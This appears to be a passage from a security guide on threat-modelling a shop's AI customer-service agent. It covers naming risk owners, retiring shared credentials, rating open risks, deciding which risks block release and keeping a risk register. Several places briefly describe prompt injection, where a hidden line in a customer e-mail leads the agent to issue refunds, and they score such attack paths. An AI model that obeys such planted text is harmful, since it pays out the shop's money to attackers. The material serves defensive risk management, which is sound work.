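| Has someone set a retention period that suits both investigations and the law? | The missing decision, with the personal data in the log and the person who has to decide |

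## Naming an owner for each part and each risk

Almost every entry the shop's team has written needs a named person to act on it, whether that means testing the refund cap, writing the missing recipient check or deciding how long to keep customers' e-mails. The team adds an "Owner" column and fills in most of it within an hour, but later finds that people read the heading differently. The developer listed for refunds thought she was agreeing to keep the refund service running, while the head of operations thought the developer had agreed to answer for wrong refunds.

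### Five jobs called "owner"

- **Running the system.** The support manager operates the agent from day to day and can switch it off.
- **Maintaining a tool or data source.** The payments developer keeps the refund service working and approves changes to it.
- **Building a control.** Somebody has to program each missing limit and test it.
- **Answering for an account.** This person decides which programs may use a login, what it permits and when its password changes.
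- **Accepting a risk.** The risk owner is the named person with authority to accept a risk or pay for its removal.

In T10, an attacker obtains many refunds of up to $500 each. Suppose the team names only the payments developer as owner. She could program an hourly limit in an afternoon, but the right limit depends on how long customers will wait for their money and how much the shop is prepared to lose. She can't decide either of these, which is probably why the limit hasn't been set. She would also be judging her own work if she accepted the risk that her limit left.

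Naming only the head of operations as owner doesn't work either. He can choose the number, but he can't write the code and won't be watching the refunds overnight.

In a company of four people, one person may do all five jobs. Recording the jobs separately is still useful, because the company will divide them between people when it hires someone.

The forms in the MAESTRO playbook's *Templates* allow the owner of a control to be a team or an individual, but require the owner of a residual risk to be a specific person, identified by name and role.

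Companies' answers also vary with the job they are asked about. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey. Asked who determines how agents log in and what they can access, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development and 19% IT. On who is responsible after an agent does something unintended, 18% named business or product owners and 15% didn't know.

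### How unclear ownership shows itself

A part has no owner if its owner field is blank or names a department instead of a person. A quick check is to ask who would be called if the part broke tonight. For the import folder that supplies the agent with courier news, the shop can't name anyone.

When two teams own the same risk, each may think the other is responsible for it. For example, a shop's finance staff might believe the developers make sure that the daily refund report is complete, while the developers believe finance would notice a missing refund. Asking both teams in the same meeting usually exposes this misunderstanding, which separate conversations may miss because each team can give a reassuring answer.

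**A team without authority owns the risk.** The team can only recommend that someone else fix it, so the same recommendation appears in one quarterly report after another. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a survey in which chief information and technology officers approved 54.5% of agent deployments and security leaders were largely absent from the decision. If a company that approves agents this way makes its security team the owner of an agent's risks, the team is responsible for a deployment it had no power to stop.

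**The owner has left.** This is the hardest case to notice on paper because the entry looks complete. The signs are bounced e-mails, missed review dates, and accounts whose creator field shows a disabled login.

The shop's threat model may assign a duty to the supplier while the supplier's terms assign it to the shop. Often nobody compares the two documents until after a loss. The shop can find the conflict earlier by asking the supplier to confirm in writing that it accepts the duty. If the supplier replies only with a link to its general terms, the team should treat the duty as unassigned.

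### Agents and accounts without owners

Most figures on missing owners come from surveys paid for by companies that sell a remedy. For *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security and governance software for agents, sponsored the survey. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 34% put the share between 26% and 50%.

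Baron's survey is more informative about the accounts that agents use. In it, 43% of organisations let agents act through shared or generic service accounts, as the shop does. A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, and another 9% said rarely or never. The finding that 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's comes from the same survey, so it is not independent of these results.

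SecurityBrief US reports that in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted in August and September 2025, 78% of 383 respondents had no formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. Oasis Security, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey. About half (51%) named unclear ownership and overly broad access as their main difficulties, but the figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how many had trouble with ownership.

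Agents can also outlive the projects that created them. In an Enterprise Management Associates survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or ended. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many of those pilots still had credentials and access to live systems. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) describes a survey of 418 professionals for Token Security, which found that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

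The surveys probably understate how many agents have no owner, since respondents can't count agents they don't know about. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*, reports on a November survey of 214 leaders for the company NewCore. Most were confident they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of those had found an unapproved or unknown agent in the past year.

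Recording an owner's name may also do little to make accountability clear. Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals for *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026). In the survey, 85% said that every agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said accountability was clear. If both figures are right, at least 43% had named owners for everything but still lacked clear accountability. However, Ivanti's press release (2026) describes the 85% as having AI policies or oversight mechanisms, a much weaker claim, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

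Together, the surveys make it likely that agents without owners are common. They are weaker evidence about the harm this causes, because none compares losses between companies that assign owners to their agents and companies that don't.

### Three tests for a risk owner

**Can this person stop the system?** The risk owner must be able to order a shutdown and have someone on duty who will carry it out. The shop should ask for a demonstration, because people overestimate how easy this is. In the NewCore survey, two out of three leaders couldn't shut an agent off in one step. Companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-step shut-off. But Zorz notes that the survey can't show which came first, and careful companies may do both.

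The owner of a risk should be able to pay for the fix, including developers' time and any software. Otherwise, they can only accept the risk or pass it on, and accepting it is easier.

The owner of a risk should be someone who will answer for the loss, either because the money comes out of their budget or because their own manager will ask them about it. Otherwise, they can accept risks at someone else's expense. For example, a sales manager who wants instant refunds has little reason to worry about losses that appear in the finance department's accounts.

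Suppose the shop's head of operations may approve up to $50,000 of spending or loss. The candidates for T10 compare like this:

| Candidate | Stop the agent? | Pay for the fix? | Answer for the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments developer | Only the refund tool | No | No |
| Support manager | Yes | No | No |
| Head of operations | Yes, through the support manager | Up to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 |
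| Managing director | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the original limits, an overnight attack could cost $10.8 million, and only the managing director, if anyone, can own that risk. The tighter limits reduce the exposure to $3,000, so the head of operations could own it instead. Because the right owner depends on which controls exist, the team should review the owner whenever it recalculates the loss.

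For each risk, the team should choose the most junior person who passes all three tests. The managing director passes them for every risk, but would probably approve forty entries without reading them.

### A named person from the business side

MAESTRO requires every accepted or deferred risk to have a named owner who monitors and reviews it, and says that risk owners should be business stakeholders, not only technical staff. Naming an individual helps because when "Operations" owns a risk, each person there can assume that a colleague has reviewed it, and no one person is accountable if the review is forgotten.

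The case for the business side is that accepting a risk means weighing a possible loss against something the company wants, such as faster refunds. Engineers can estimate the loss, but they don't usually decide how much quick service is worth. But a business manager may not understand the risk. If the entry reads "the cap is enforced at prompt level", the head of operations could easily think the cap works. So the engineers also have to describe the consequence: "A customer's e-mail could make the agent pay out any amount, and we would find out the next morning."

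The main objection to naming individuals is that an entry loses its owner when the named person leaves. An entry assigned to "head of operations" still has an owner after a change of staff. But only a person can confirm having read an entry, and a new head of operations would inherit every risk on the first day, perhaps without hearing about any of them.

Recording both a role and a name, as *Templates* does, answers most of the objection. The role determines who takes over, and the name shows who last agreed to own the entry. When the named person no longer holds the role, the entry is open again until the new person confirms it. The organization also needs to notice the change, most simply by having personnel staff search the threat model and the list of accounts for a person's name when that person leaves or changes jobs.

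NewCore's chief executive suggests attaching an owner's name to each agent's login in the system that issues and withdraws credentials, under the rule "no owner, no credential". This would be more reliable than a spreadsheet, provided the system withdraws the credential or alerts someone when the owner leaves.

### Dividing responsibility with a supplier

Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The shop rents its model, but it built an agent around that model and put the agent into use under its own name, so it is probably the agent's provider as well as its deployer. The supplier is the provider of the general-purpose model and must document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it.

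For high-risk systems, the provider is responsible for risk management and technical documentation. The deployer has to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to the first of the three tests. A deployer can become a provider, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk. These duties are postponed and probably won't cover the shop's agent, but the roles are still a useful way to divide the work.

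NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides responsibility by task, such as design, deployment and operation, so one company can have several roles. NIST advises organisations to document who does what, make executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, and assign someone to deactivate a system that misbehaves. It also warns that a developer and a deployer may measure risk differently. A supplier could reasonably rate prompt injection as low risk for its model in general, while the shop rates it high because its agent can pay out money.

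ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify companies against it. Its controls include allocating responsibilities between the organisation and its suppliers, partners and customers. A certificate is therefore evidence that a supplier has a procedure for dividing responsibilities, but the shop still has to find out which ones the supplier has accepted.

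None of the three settles who pays when a hidden line in an e-mail leads to a refund. The shop has to work that out with its supplier, and a reasonable division might be:

| Matter | Supplier | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages stored by the supplier | Secures them and deletes them after 30 days | Removes names and addresses before sending |
| A new model version | Announces it in advance | Repeats its tests before switching |
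| Prompt injection | Trains the model to resist it and reports known weaknesses | Limits what the agent can do, and bears the loss |
| Wrong refunds | No duty | Prevents, detects and pays for them |

MAESTRO lets a team classify a risk as transferred, for example through insurance or a supplier's service agreement, but requires a named owner only for accepted and deferred risks. A transferred risk could therefore have no owner at the company, even though a contract usually transfers only part of the financial loss. If the supplier leaks customers' messages and its liability is limited to one month's fee, the shop has to bear any further cost and answer its customers' complaints. The shop should name its own owner for every transferred risk to check whether the supplier meets its obligations.

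### The account whose creator has left

The database administrator looks up who created the shared service account that the agent uses for its queries. It was a developer who left the shop two years ago. Nobody has changed its password since, so the developer may still know it.

The shop could simply reassign the account by entering a new name. That takes five minutes and would be enough if one program used it. But the warehouse and accounting programs use it too, so the new owner would answer for three departments' programs and couldn't cut off the agent without also stopping the warehouse. No single person can sensibly own this account, so the shop decides to replace it:

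1. **Name a temporary owner today.** The database administrator takes the account for 90 days, with the head of operations as owner of the risk. Without this step, it would stay ownerless while everyone investigates.
2. **Block logins from unknown machines.** Changing the password at once would shut out the former developer but would also stop any program nobody remembered to update. If the database accepts logins only from the shop's own servers, the old password is much less useful to an outsider. If the shop can't restrict logins, or sees any sign of misuse, it should change the password immediately and put up with the disruption.
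3. **Find everything that uses the account.** The database's connection log shows which machines log in. A job that runs once a quarter has only about a one in three chance of appearing in 30 days of logs, so the administrator also searches the shop's code and settings for the account's name. The search turns up a fourth user, a script that prepares the quarterly sales tax figures.
4. **Create a separate account for each program.** Each gets only the rights its program needs, and an owner who can decide to switch that program off. If the head of operations approves the delivery-date tool, its read-only account goes to the support manager.
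5. **Move the programs one at a time.** After each move, the administrator checks the log to confirm that the program has stopped using the old account.
6. **Disable the old account without deleting it.** The administrator does this on a weekday morning, when people are at work to notice problems. If something stops, the shop has found another user and can quickly restore access while it creates a proper account.
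7. **Delete it after a full quarter.** The administrator first checks whether any tables or scheduled jobs belong to the account, because deleting it could break them, and then removes the old password from every file that contains it.

Because of the quarter-long wait, the administrator's 90 days will run out before the work is finished. The head of operations should extend the period in writing, or the account will again have no owner just when everyone thinks the problem is solved.

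The administrator should move the agent off the shared account first, because it is the only program there that takes instructions from strangers. As soon as the other three programs have moved, the administrator should change the old password, in case a copy remains somewhere the agent can read.

### Checklist for ownership

| Question | What to record if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does each component, tool and data source have a maintainer who has confirmed the job? | "No maintainer", with a temporary name and a date for a permanent one |
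| Does one current employee answer for each account the agent uses? | "Ownerless account", with every program that uses it and the plan to reassign or replace it |
| Does each risk have an individual owner, recorded by name and role? | An open risk, with the person who will appoint the owner |
| Can that owner stop the system, pay for the fix and answer for the loss? | The test the owner fails, and the most junior person who passes all three |
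| Would the team learn within a week that an owner had left or changed jobs? | "Ownership unconfirmed", with the step to add to the leaving procedure |
| Has the supplier confirmed in writing each duty the threat model assigns to it? | "Nobody covers this", with the shop's own owner for the risk |

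## Rating open risks and deciding which block release

The shop's team now has about forty open risks and one engineer to work on them. It has to decide which to address first, and which are serious enough to keep part of the agent switched off in the meantime.

Teams usually rate a risk by how bad it would be and how likely it is. Open risks are hard to rate this way because the missing fact is often the one that determines the likelihood. For example, a customer's e-mail might make the agent refund $5,000. Rating this risk "medium" would be wrong whether or not the refund service enforces the $500 cap. If it does, the refund is close to impossible. If the cap is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, a patient attacker would probably succeed.

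Every likelihood estimate depends on the estimator's beliefs. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* points out that these include tacit assumptions, such as unstated beliefs about how the system works. When the team writes "unlikely" next to the $5,000 refund, it is assuming that it is right about where the cap is.

### How bad, how likely, how sure

In *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, Goerlandt and Reniers (2016) distinguish uncertainty about whether an event will happen from uncertainty about the evidence. A probability expresses only the first kind. Suppose the shop estimates a 20% chance that a parcel arrives late and a 20% chance that the import folder contains text from outside the company. The parcel estimate comes from thousands of deliveries, while the folder estimate is an engineer's guess. One more delivery would barely change the parcel estimate, but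 checking the folder could move the other estimate to nearly 0% or 100%.

The team should therefore record its confidence separately from the risk's severity and likelihood. Goerlandt and Reniers reproduce a scheme that rates uncertainty as low only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts agree and the phenomena are well understood. A serious failure on any one of these conditions makes uncertainty high. Almost every open risk would start with high uncertainty under this scheme, so the three confidence levels the shop already applies to assumptions are more useful.

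Some methods combine confidence with the other judgements. *CART* (2026), a system that attacks language models to find their weaknesses, scores each failure by a weighted average of severity, reach, reproducibility and confidence. With equal weights, a failure rated 5 for severity, 5 for reach and 3 for reproducibility, with 20% confidence, scores 3.5 out of 5, the same as a failure rated 3 on all three with 100% confidence. This works badly for open risks, because low confidence lowers the priority of the entries that most need a check. It may be reasonable for sorting test results, some of which are false alarms.

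### Four ways to rank

The team can rate each risk by **severity times likelihood**, giving each a number, often from 1 to 5, and multiplying them. This is quick, but the numbers are only ranks. Severity 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as severity 2, so the product has no clear meaning. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiation treatment report, lists this among the weaknesses of its own multiplied scores and adds that very different combinations can give the same product.

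Likelihood is easier to rate with wider levels that have fixed meanings, because a team that can't tell 3% from 5% can often tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses levels that each cover a tenfold range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and a table that combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

**The MAESTRO formula.** MAESTRO ranks planned controls by this formula:

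priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) / implementation cost

The implementation gap is how much of the control is still missing. The playbook describes the levels in words, so each team has to choose its own numbers. Because the formula includes cost, it helps in planning the engineer's week. But a cheap fix for a small problem can outrank an expensive fix for a critical one, so a high score doesn't mean a risk is serious.

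Microsoft sets priority by impact alone and uses likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may go to people for review, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Microsoft leaves likelihood out of priority because even rare failures happen often at large scale. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions would happen 1,000 times a day in a service with a billion interactions a day. This reason is much weaker for the shop, where the same failure would happen about once every 500 days at 2,000 conversations a day. The rule still suits open risks because a team can usually estimate the damage before it knows the likelihood. However, people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost anything, and then most entries get top priority.

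**Scoring whole attack paths.** Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, analyse an AI assistant for healthcare. They draw a tree for each goal an attacker might have, with the steps towards it underneath, and score each step with a formula from CVSS, a standard system for rating software flaws:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

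Each factor is a number that is higher when the attack is easier. The score uses the easiest step when the attacker can choose between steps, and the hardest when the attack needs several. It counts impact only once, at the goal, so a step shared by several attacks doesn't add to the damage each time. Prompt injection gets 3.89 for exploitability and 3.60 for impact, which add up to 7.49 and round up to 7.5 out of 10.

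The method is best at comparing fixes. Protecting one of five ways to reach the prompt barely helped, because attackers could use the other four. Protecting all five reduced exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62, and guardrails on the prompts alone reduced it to 2.22. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each control a cost level from 1 to 4.

Its absolute scores are less informative. Many different attacks tie at about 7.5, as Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge, and the scores for some steps come from older software flaws that only resemble them. Logging and alerts don't change the score. Human approval lowers a step's score from 2.22 to 1.62 whether or not people read the requests carefully.

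### Two risks in a different order

The shop compares two entries by rating severity and likelihood from 1 to 4, the implementation gap from 0 to 2, and cost from 1 to 3. In the first entry, a database query deletes the customer table. In the second, the agent quotes an outdated returns rule from a wiki page nobody has reviewed.

| | Deleted customer table | Outdated returns rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | 2 |
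| Likelihood | 1 | 4 |
| Implementation gap | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of the control | 1 (replace the query tool) | 3 (review every page and every later edit) |
| Severity × likelihood | 4 | **8** |
| MAESTRO formula | **8** | 5.3 |
| Impact first | **Ahead** | Behind |

Multiplying severity by likelihood ranks the returns rule first. The other two methods rank the customer table first, though the two risks would tie in MAESTRO's formula if reviewing the wiki had a cost score of 2. Nagaraja and Bahsi's method can't score the returns rule properly because that risk involves no attacker.

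The customer table should come first. Its likelihood of 1 is a guess, because nobody has tried to make the agent delete anything. If a test showed it should be 3, the product would rise from 4 to 12 and the order would reverse. Ranking by impact gives the same order before and after the test.

The shop can sort most open risks by impact and use MAESTRO's formula to break ties. The returns rule can't wait indefinitely, though, because it may mislead customers every day.

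### The case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, usually coloured from green to red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox also argues that the categories in a matrix can't support good decisions about spending, and that two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

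The errors are worst when likely risks are mild and severe ones are rare. Suppose a matrix has two levels on each side, divided at a 50% chance per year and a loss of $50,000:

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Rating | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent promises too many vouchers | 60% | $10,000 | Medium | $6,000 |
| Agent leaks a list of addresses | 5% | $60,000 | Medium | $3,000 |
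| Customers obtain false refunds | 45% | $45,000 | Low | $20,250 |

The risk rated "low" causes more than twice as much loss as the other two combined. Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because ranking the risks at random would do better on average. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), this mix of frequent, mild risks and rare, severe ones is quite common.

*Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023) defends the use of risk matrices. Talbot says that critics choose badly designed examples, that few organisations use a grid as small as two by two, and that nobody should multiply the ratings. He says a competent team studies the threats before using a matrix and evaluates each risk separately afterwards, so it never bases spending on a risk's colour in the matrix. He also recommends combining related risks, which usually shortens a list of several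 hundred to between 30 and 50. Talbot promotes risk assessment software that includes matrices.

Some of Talbot's argument is convincing. A finer grid reduces the errors, though it doesn't remove them, and Cox himself concludes that people should use matrices "with caution", which Talbot accepts. Talbot's point that many successful organisations use matrices is weak, because those organisations may succeed for other reasons. He also says that frequent, mild risks and rare, severe ones are a challenge for every tool, but a team that can estimate chances and losses, as in the table above, can multiply them and get the order right.

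Risks can be ranked even when nobody has figures for them. *AI Harmonics* (2025) cites research in related fields in which ranked scales gave reproducible priorities despite scarce data, although a reproducible order can still be wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes matrices as useful for showing senior managers the main issues without too much detail.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix of flood risks scored 7.60 out of 18 on questions comparing risks, and people who read a short text scored 7.21, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, each level stood for a fivefold increase, and labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39. The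 participants were members of the public, so engineers might do better, but relabelling takes little effort.

The shop can therefore present its risks to the head of operations in a matrix, with a dollar range and a yearly frequency on each level. It should mark the low-confidence entries, because a guess and a measured figure look the same there.

### Rating an assumption

The team can rate each assumption by the worst threat it excludes from the analysis, since an assumption does no harm by itself and so has no obvious severity. A1 assumes that the refund service enforces the cap. If it doesn't, a misplaced decimal point might cost a few thousand dollars and a thief with the agent's credentials might take far more, so A1 gets the rating for the theft. Averaging the threats' ratings would make an assumption look safer each time someone linked another minor threat to it.

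The team should judge that worst threat by counting only its tested controls. A1 matters less if a tested control would stop most of the harm even when A1 is false.

In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues also consider the evidence. They developed their method for nuclear power plants and applied it to flooding. They rate an assumption as very critical if the knowledge behind it is weak and an error could push the risk past the safety limit. They rate it as not critical if the knowledge is strong and an error is unlikely or wouldn't affect the decision. A middle rating covers assumptions that may well be wrong but wouldn't push the risk past the limit by themselves. Analysts can rely on one of these only if all the other assumptions are rated not critical, because several moderate errors together could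 still exceed the limit.

### When checking pays

The import folder, which the engineer found while tracing the agent's prompts, can be used to work out whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the folder holds text from outside the company, and that the expected loss if it does is $60,000. Tracing the files costs $2,000. A fix, having staff review the files before the agent can read them, costs $8,000.

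| Choice | Cost if the text is from outside | Cost if it is not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $60,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Fix at once | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Check first, then fix if necessary | $10,000 | $2,000 | $3,600 |

Checking first is cheapest. To see how much this depends on the 20% chance, we can replace it with *p*. On average, doing nothing costs 60,000*p*, fixing at once costs 8,000, and checking first costs 2,000 + 8,000*p*.

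- Checking beats doing nothing when 2,000 + 8,000*p* < 60,000*p*, so when *p* is above about 4%.
- Checking beats fixing at once when 2,000 + 8,000*p* < 8,000, so when *p* is below 75%.

The engineer's guess can therefore be far off without changing the decision.

The most the shop should pay for a check is the expected value of perfect information. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) defines this as the price at which a decision-maker no longer cares whether to buy the information. If the check were free, the shop would pay only for the fix, one time in five, for an average of $1,600. Without a check, its best choice costs $8,000. The information is therefore worth $6,400 to a shop that cares only about average cost, and buying it for $2,000 saves $4,400 on average.

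These sums take three things for granted:

- **A perfect check.** If tracing missed outside text 30% of the time, checking first would cost $6,720 on average, which is still less than fixing at once. If it missed more than about 42%, fixing at once would be cheaper.
- **A complete fix.** If the fix prevented only 90% of the loss, checking first would cost $4,800 and fixing at once $9,200, so the order would stay the same.
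- **A sound loss estimate.** This is probably the weakest of the three figures. At a 20% chance, checking beats doing nothing only if the loss is above $18,000. The true loss could be up to 70% below the estimate before the decision changed, a limit that Bani-Mustafa and colleagues would call the margin of deviation.

The sums also don't include any loss while the engineer is tracing the files, so the folder should stay disconnected until the tracing is finished. If nobody misses the courier news, leaving the folder disconnected permanently would cost less than any of the three choices.

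A check is useful only if its result could change what the team does. For example, the team doesn't need to estimate how likely an attacker is to use the agent's unneeded write access to every database table, because the shop should remove that access either way.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests an overall limit on spending, based on a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb. They showed that under broad assumptions, the best investment in security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The folder's expected loss is $12,000, so the limit is about $4,400. Fixing at once exceeds that limit, unlike checking first, but is still $4,000 better than doing nothing. The result assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, which isn't true of an all-or-nothing fix, so the limit makes more sense for a whole security budget than for a single entry.

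### What should block release

For a new agent, blocking release means postponing the launch. The shop's agent is already running, so there it means switching off the tool concerned or holding back the next version. An open risk should block release if any of these is true:

- **The worst case exceeds what the risk owner may accept**, and no tested control limits it.
- **Nobody can undo the harm**, or nobody has shown that they can.
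- **The company has ruled the outcome out completely**, and only the model's behaviour prevents it. Microsoft advises teams to set "never do" boundaries early, and MAESTRO gives zero tolerance for losing financial data as an example.
- **No named person can stop the system and answer for the loss.**
- **The harm could continue unnoticed**, because no record or alert would reveal it in time.

Applied to some of the shop's entries, the conditions give this:

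| Open risk | Block? | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| A query could delete the customer table | Yes | Switches off database queries until the delivery-date tool is ready |
| Nobody has tested the refund cap | Yes | Staff issue refunds until the engineer has tested the cap and an hourly limit |
| The e-mail tool doesn't check recipients | Yes | Staff send the agent's drafts until the check works |
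| The origin of the import folder is unknown | Not while it is disconnected | Traces the files first |
| The model's training data is unknown | No, once tested limits restrict every tool | Keeps the limits and the approved supplier exclusion |
| Some wiki pages may be out of date | No | Reviews the pages about returns first and corrects wrong answers |

Only the tools that can do serious harm stop working, and the agent can still answer questions and draft replies. MAESTRO similarly recommends human approval as a quick way to reduce risk while engineers build something better. Its schedule allows up to 30 days for critical threats whose controls don't exist yet. Building the controls may take that long, but that is too long to leave the customer table exposed when the shop can switch off queries today.

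Some features will never meet the conditions. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm, rather than accept the risk by default. If the shop can't make instant refunds safe, it can offer next-day refunds instead.

### Treating every unknown as the worst case

A stricter policy would be to assume the worst about everything nobody has checked. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) does something similar for tests of AI systems. Every way a test could fail starts with a likelihood of 1.0, and the test's developers improve their score by showing what they have done about it. Assuming the worst keeps a team from lowering its risk rating by not looking, which it could do if unknowns counted as harmless.

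Making every open risk block release causes a longer delay. If a threat model has forty open risks and each takes two days to settle, one engineer needs 80 working days, or sixteen weeks. If only six of them block release, the wait is 12 working days.

The delay from a single entry can be trivial. Without the refund tool, staff have to issue about 200 refunds a day by hand, which costs $200 a day at two minutes each and $30 an hour. Testing the cap takes an afternoon, and the original limits could let an attacker take $900,000 in half an hour, so assuming the worst is clearly right here.

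It can also lead to bad choices. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues warn that when analysts compare options using different degrees of caution, the option that looks safer may be the riskier one. Suppose the shop assumes the worst about the agent but makes ordinary estimates for the call centre that would replace it. It might then move its customers' data to 300 contractors whose security nobody has examined.

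Delaying release won't resolve some unknowns. For example, the shop can't establish what its supplier's model was trained on. It can still assume that the model is hostile and limit its tools until the largest possible loss is one the head of operations has the authority to accept.

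## Keeping the register and closing entries

The shop has switched off database queries and automatic refunds, and its staff now send the e-mails that the agent drafts. In a few weeks someone will want the refund tool back because customers are complaining about the wait, and the team will need a record of what the engineer had to test first. The team keeps this record in a risk register, which lists each open or residual risk until someone closes it.

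### What an entry records

| Field | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Statement | One sentence saying what nobody has confirmed, decided, built or assigned |
| Kind | One of the seven kinds of open risk |
| Threats affected | The threats that return or get worse if the matter turns out badly |
| Rating | The impact of the worst of those threats, and the team's confidence in that rating |
| Evidence | What someone has read, inspected or tested, with the date and version |
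| Owner | The risk owner's name and role |
| Next action | One step, and the person who will take it |
| Due date | The original date, with any later date beside it |
| Trigger events | Changes that reopen the entry before its scheduled review |
| State | Open, awaiting a check, or closed in one of four ways |

The US government has long used a similar list, the plan of action and milestones, which federal agencies must keep for weaknesses in their computer systems. The handbook from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, gives examples of good and bad next actions. A bad example is "Ensure that audit logs are periodically reviewed", which only restates the goal. The good version has four dated steps, ending with a follow-up meeting to check that the reviews are taking place. At the shop, a good next action would be "Send the refund service requests for $500.00 and $500.01", not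 "Secure the refund tool".

CMS also forbids changing the scheduled completion date once the agency has reported a weakness. If the work runs late, the entry's status changes to "delayed" and the new date goes in a separate field, with an explanation. The shop should copy this rule, because otherwise an entry whose due date has moved five times looks on schedule.

### Four ways to close an entry

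| Closing state | When it applies | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The facts are as the team believed | A test or inspection result, with the date, the version and the name of whoever did it |
| Fixed | Someone built the control, removed the right or took on the duty | A failed attempt to get past the control on the running system, or the new owner's written confirmation |
| Accepted | Someone with authority decides to live with the risk | A signature, a reason and an expiry date |
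| Transferred | Another party takes on part of the work or the loss | The contract clause, the other party's confirmation, and the part of the loss it doesn't cover |

If a check shows that the team was wrong, the entry stays open and usually changes kind.

The person who did the work shouldn't close the entry. At CMS, finished work is marked "pending verification". A risk adviser closes critical and high entries, and the system's own security officer closes the rest, subject to spot checks. When an entry came from a penetration test, the hired testers attack the system again before they close the entry. The shop has only one engineer, but the database administrator can run the tests on the engineer's work.

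Accepted and transferred entries are no longer open risks, but they stay on the register as residual risks. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has an example in its older rules. Its *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* required companies to keep approved exceptions on the "Open" tab of their spreadsheet. Flaws that only a supplier could fix stayed there too, and the company had to ask the supplier for an update at least once a month.

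For residual risks, *Templates* has a form with ten fields. Suppose the engineer has built and tested the tighter refund limits ($50 per refund and ten refunds an hour). The form for T10, the threat of many small refunds, might then look like this:

| Field | Shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Residual risk ID | RR4 |
| Threat ID | T10 |
| Inherent risk | High |
| Mitigation effectiveness | High |
| Implementation status | Implemented |
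| Residual risk level | Low |
| Disposition | Accepted |
| Risk owner | Paul Meyer, head of operations |
| Review schedule | Annually |
| Trigger events | A change to the refund service, its limits or the approval rule |

The disposition can be "mitigated", "accepted", "transferred" or "deferred". "Deferred" means the team plans a control but hasn't built it, and it requires a target date. It is the easiest choice to abuse, because a team can postpone the same control every quarter without anyone deciding to accept the risk. The form has no field for evidence, so the shop should link each form to the register entries that supply the evidence. RR4, for instance, depends on the test of the hourly limit.

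### Review dates and repair deadlines

MAESTRO sets a review interval and a repair window for each rating. The US rules set only repair deadlines by rating:

| Rating | MAESTRO: review | MAESTRO: repair | CMS: repair | FedRAMP's older rules: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Monthly | Within 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| High | Quarterly | 30–90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Medium | Every six months | 90–180 days | 90 days | 90 days |
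| Low | Yearly | After 180 days | 365 days | 180 days |

MAESTRO allows more time and sets no final deadline for low risks. This is partly because its windows include time to design and build new controls, whereas many entries in a government plan need only a software update or a changed setting. CMS counts from the day someone identified the weakness, so a team can't gain time by entering it late.

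Under these review intervals, a team that wrongly rates a risk as low doesn't have to look at it again for a year, so the worst rating errors also last longest. A yearly review is therefore safe only if trigger events can reopen the entry sooner.

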